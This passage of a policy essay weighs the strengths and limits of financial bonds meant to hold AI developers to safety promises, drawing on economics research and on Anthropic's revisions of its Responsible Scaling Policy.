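Even a large bond may not deter a developer that will go bankrupt unless it releases its model this month. If it waits and fails, the trustee returns the deposit, but the money goes to creditors, including the developer's computing suppliers, and the shareholders get nothing. If it releases early, it forfeits the deposit but may survive. Its owners therefore have a strong reason to gamble, as the owners of a failing oil company may when deciding whether to plug a well. Anthropic and OpenAI have too much cash to be in this position now, but their computing contracts could put them in it if revenue stopped growing.

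Forfeiting the deposit may also do little to deter a company whose leaders want something other than money. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and they would keep those votes if the company forfeited $13.8 billion. Someone who wanted to control a powerful technology, or who believed that humanity's survival depended on the right company building it first, might be willing to lose the deposit.

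Expecting money to matter less in future has a more limited effect. Suppose a manager thinks AI will soon transform the economy and values a dollar next year at ten cents today. The $13.8 billion bond deters him only as much as $1.38 billion would. But if the breach would earn the company $2 billion next year, he values that at only $200 million, so the bond still works. The bond fails if the breach brings power instead of money, or if the money arrives now and the forfeiture comes after years of appeals.

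Even a developer that cares only about power needs money while the race continues, because it has to pay for computing. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI will probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute", CNA reports. A loss of $13.8 billion would equal about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay under its purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027. A developer that breached would therefore give up some of its chance of winning later for a few weeks' advantage now. This would be no reason to hold back if it believed the model it was about to train would settle the race.

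## What does a gain-sized bond leave undone?

Suppose a developer posts a $13.8 billion bond, waits the full ten weeks and releases a model that passed every test on the list. The bond has made the developer keep its promise, so the trustee returns the money. Three months later, the model helps someone cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the victims get nothing from the bond.

### Paying the victims

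Victims would get little even if the developer had broken its promise. A forfeited $13.8 billion is 1.4% of a $1 trillion loss and less than 0.1% of a $16 trillion one. The forfeiture could also reduce what they recover in court. If a developer with $50 billion forfeits $13.8 billion to the treasury in week six, only $36.2 billion is left for victims to claim. The government could avoid this by holding forfeited deposits for some years in a fund for anyone the model harms.

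Deterring a breach and compensating victims are separate tasks that need different sums. Polinsky and Che (1991) made a similar point about lawsuits in *Decoupling Liability*. The amount a defendant pays affects how careful he is, and the amount a plaintiff receives affects whether she sues, so the law can set the two amounts separately.

US nuclear regulation already divides the work in roughly this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects plants and can fine an operator that breaks its rules, even if no one is hurt. After an accident, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes insurers and the owners of all the country's large reactors pay victims up to about $16 billion in total.

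AI has no such pool. The shared residual liability that Friedman proposed would create one, but even the combined assets of the frontier developers would not cover losses in the trillions. Governments and victims would bear most of those losses under any scheme.

### Faults that no test looks for

In the examples so far, finishing the tests removes all the danger. Real tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to list, so a developer could pass all of them and neglect everything else.

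Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why paying people for the part of a job that is easy to measure can make them do the job worse overall. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity.

Suppose an hour of measured work is worth b₁ to the employer and an hour of unmeasured work is worth b₂. Each extra hour of measured work takes k hours away from unmeasured work. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

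b₁ − k × b₂.

If b₁ is $1,000, b₂ is $1,500 and k is a half, the employer should pay $250 an hour for the measured work, not $1,000. If k is two-thirds or more, the employer should pay nothing extra for that work. A fixed salary is then better, provided the worker will willingly do some of both jobs.

A developer's safety staff face the same choice. Suppose a new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, with 0.4 percentage points from listed faults and 0.6 from unlisted ones. Without a bond, the staff divide their time and remove half of each, leaving a risk of 0.5%. With a bond, the developer moves everyone to the listed tests, and they remove all of the listed risk but none of the rest, leaving 0.6%. The developer has kept its promise, but the expected harm to the public is $1 billion higher than it would have been without the bond.

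Anthropic has reported something like this without any bond. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger security before the company could release more capable models. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that this led the company to concentrate on a few measures, mainly a limit on how fast data can leave its computers, which makes a model harder to steal. He worries that Anthropic therefore put too little into the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wider range of threats. He also warns that people who think a requirement is unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Karnofsky led the work to replace those requirements, so he has a reason to stress their faults, but he also credits them with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse.

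A bond is less prone to this problem than a reward that keeps rising with more testing. Once the developer has finished the listed tests, more of the same testing earns it nothing, so its staff can return to other work. The designer can also reduce k by having an outside laboratory run the tests with its own staff. In the example, the laboratory would remove the 0.4 points of listed risk while the developer's staff still removed half of the unlisted risk, leaving a risk of 0.3%, compared with 0.5% without a bond.

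The bond still gives the developer no reason to look for unlisted faults. Liability for harm does, because a court can hold a developer responsible for a fault that no test covered. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) found that liability and regulation can work better together than either does alone. Regulation guarantees a minimum level of care from those who couldn't pay for the harm, while liability gives some of the others a reason to take more care than regulation requires.

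Liability adds little for the largest catastrophes, because developers could not pay the full damages. It works much better for an accident that costs $5 billion, which a developer with $50 billion could pay for in full. Passing the tests should therefore not protect a developer from lawsuits. If it did, the bond would weaken the only financial penalty for neglecting risks the tests miss.

### When a fine becomes a fee

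A bond might also change how managers think about a promise. Some would otherwise keep it because they believe they should, but once breaking it has a stated cost, they may feel free to break it and pay.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and their contracts set no penalty for parents who came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

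Over the next few weeks, lateness rose in the centres with the fine and settled at about twice the earlier level. These centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed high. There was no similar change in the four centres without a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or parents who were often late may have feared that the centre would expel their child, and then inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels.

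The second explanation is less worrying for a bond, because the contract can include a clause that forfeiture does not replace any other consequence. A developer that released its model early could still face a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the model. If guilt is the explanation, that clause may not help much.

Only six centres in the study imposed a fine, and they all charged the same amount. That amount was low compared with the roughly 1,400 shekels a month parents paid for day care and the 15 to 20 shekels an hour a babysitter charged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a fine of 500 shekels would have done.

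Another experiment by the same economists, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), did vary the amount, although it used rewards instead of fines. Students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who received only a flat fee for taking part answered 28 correctly on average. Those who also received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23. At one shekel the average was about 35, and at three shekels it was about 34.

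Later field studies of penalties have had mixed results. Holmås and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?*, found that Norwegian patients stayed in hospital longer when the care providers who should have taken them in faced fines for delay. But Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, found that video-rental customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time. The effect was stronger for larger fees but faded quickly.

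Frontier developers accepted several costly delays in 2026 without a bond, so they already have some willingness to wait, which a bond could reduce. Suppose ten developers could each gain $2 billion by releasing early, and six would wait because they think they should. The government then introduces a $1 billion bond. With the chances of forfeiture used earlier, a breach costs $750 million on average, so releasing early is still profitable. If three of the six now see the bond as a fee for early release, seven developers will release early instead of four.

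A bond above the gain avoids this, because even a developer that treats it as a fee will see that breaching loses money. With a $13.8 billion bond, the developer would pay more than $10 billion on average for a $2 billion head start. The managers' sense of duty may still weaken, but the outcome no longer depends on it. By contrast, Ørsted paid to leave its wind farm because leaving cost less than building.

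Officials should therefore not start with a small bond and raise it if developers misbehave. In Haifa, parents kept arriving late after the daycares removed the fine. Developers that had learned to pay for breaches might likewise keep thinking of them as a business expense. If a developer can't afford a bond above the gain, it may be better to have no bond for that commitment.

### Rewriting the promise

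A developer may escape a bond without breaking its promise if it can change what the promise says. Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how this can happen, although the company had no money at stake and gave serious reasons.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If Anthropic's models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). Anthropic's board could change the policy without the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, but had to consult the Trust first, as the company explained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy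 and Long Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

The pledge also had an exception. Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

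Smaller changes followed. Anthropic's revision log (2026) shows that the company once finished its safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated the standard the same month. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from then on, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were not ready. An adjudicator would have struggled to decide when Anthropic had broken that promise.

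Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. It divided the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and safeguards that Anthropic would maintain whatever its rivals did. It also introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

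Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Security against the most capable state hackers, for instance, is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report that Anthropic cited.

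Competition was also part of the explanation. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Most had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it couldn't. Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression, although they largely agree with its reasons for the revision and think an honest revision is better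 than a promise the company would not keep.

The critics relied on a promise that Anthropic had encouraged them to take seriously, but the policy allowed amendments, and Anthropic made this one openly. If a trustee had held a bond on the promise that "Anthropic will follow its Responsible Scaling Policy", the company could have dropped its commitment to pause in February and kept its deposit. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, because a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

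Karnofsky argues that revising the policy was far from easy, since he began pushing for the change a year before it happened. A year of internal argument is a real burden, but a small one compared with the $12 billion that a six-month stop might cost Anthropic. He also doubts that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. If he is right, embarrassment alone will not make a developer keep an expensive promise.

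### Who may change the text?

A bond contract could deal with amendments in three ways:

- **Forfeiture:** The developer loses the deposit if it weakens the promise, just as if it had broken it.
- **A fixed term:** Nobody can change the text until an agreed date.
- **Consent:** The developer can change the text only if an independent panel agrees.

Each makes it harder to correct a mistake. Anthropic, for example, says the three extra days it took after missing a deadline produced better evaluations, but a bond on the original text would have penalized it for taking them. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but billions of dollars in a bond would have increased that pressure. If a bond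 depends on such a threshold, someone outside the company has to decide whether the model has crossed it.

A fixed term works well for short promises. If everyone realises in week three that the ten-week testing programme is useless, the developer loses at most seven weeks, or about $3.5 billion at the daily rate used earlier. Fixing a safety framework for several years would be much riskier. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework, language models were mostly chat programs, but by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks without help. The company revised the framework seven times between September 2023 and May 2026, and some of the revisions made it stricter.

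The contract could therefore fix the rules for each model before its tests begin, and let changes apply only to later models. A developer could still weaken the rules for its next release, but it would have to do so before it knew how long the tests would take or what its rivals would be ready to launch.

A notice period would not protect a promise to stop training if certain dangers appear, because a developer may foresee having to stop long before it must. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. If the contract had let Anthropic withdraw after a year's notice, the company could have given notice then and been free before the pledge took effect. The notice period has to be longer than the developer can see ahead, but a longer period also keeps a mistaken promise in force for longer.

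Consent is more flexible, but it depends on the panel's judgement. Suppose the panel wrongly approves one in ten self-serving requests. A developer will ask whenever the gain is large, and one time in ten it will release its model early without forfeiting anything. Doubling the bond would not change this, because a release the panel has approved is not a breach. The panel should therefore have to publish its reasons, and its members should not depend on the developer for future work.

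A conditional bond could meet part of Anthropic's objection. Under the old policy, the company started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0 it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. A bond that took effect only when every leading developer had posted one would not require Anthropic to stop alone. But Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and those companies would probably refuse to post a bond.

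Anthropic's record since February gives some support to his preference for flexible goals. The company promised to build an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic no longer had a pledge to pause, but in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

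Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the first goal, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time". A bond could formalise those that an outsider can check, such as a waiting period with a fixed length. Goals that depend on research nobody has done are better left without a bond, because the company may learn that it chose the wrong goals.
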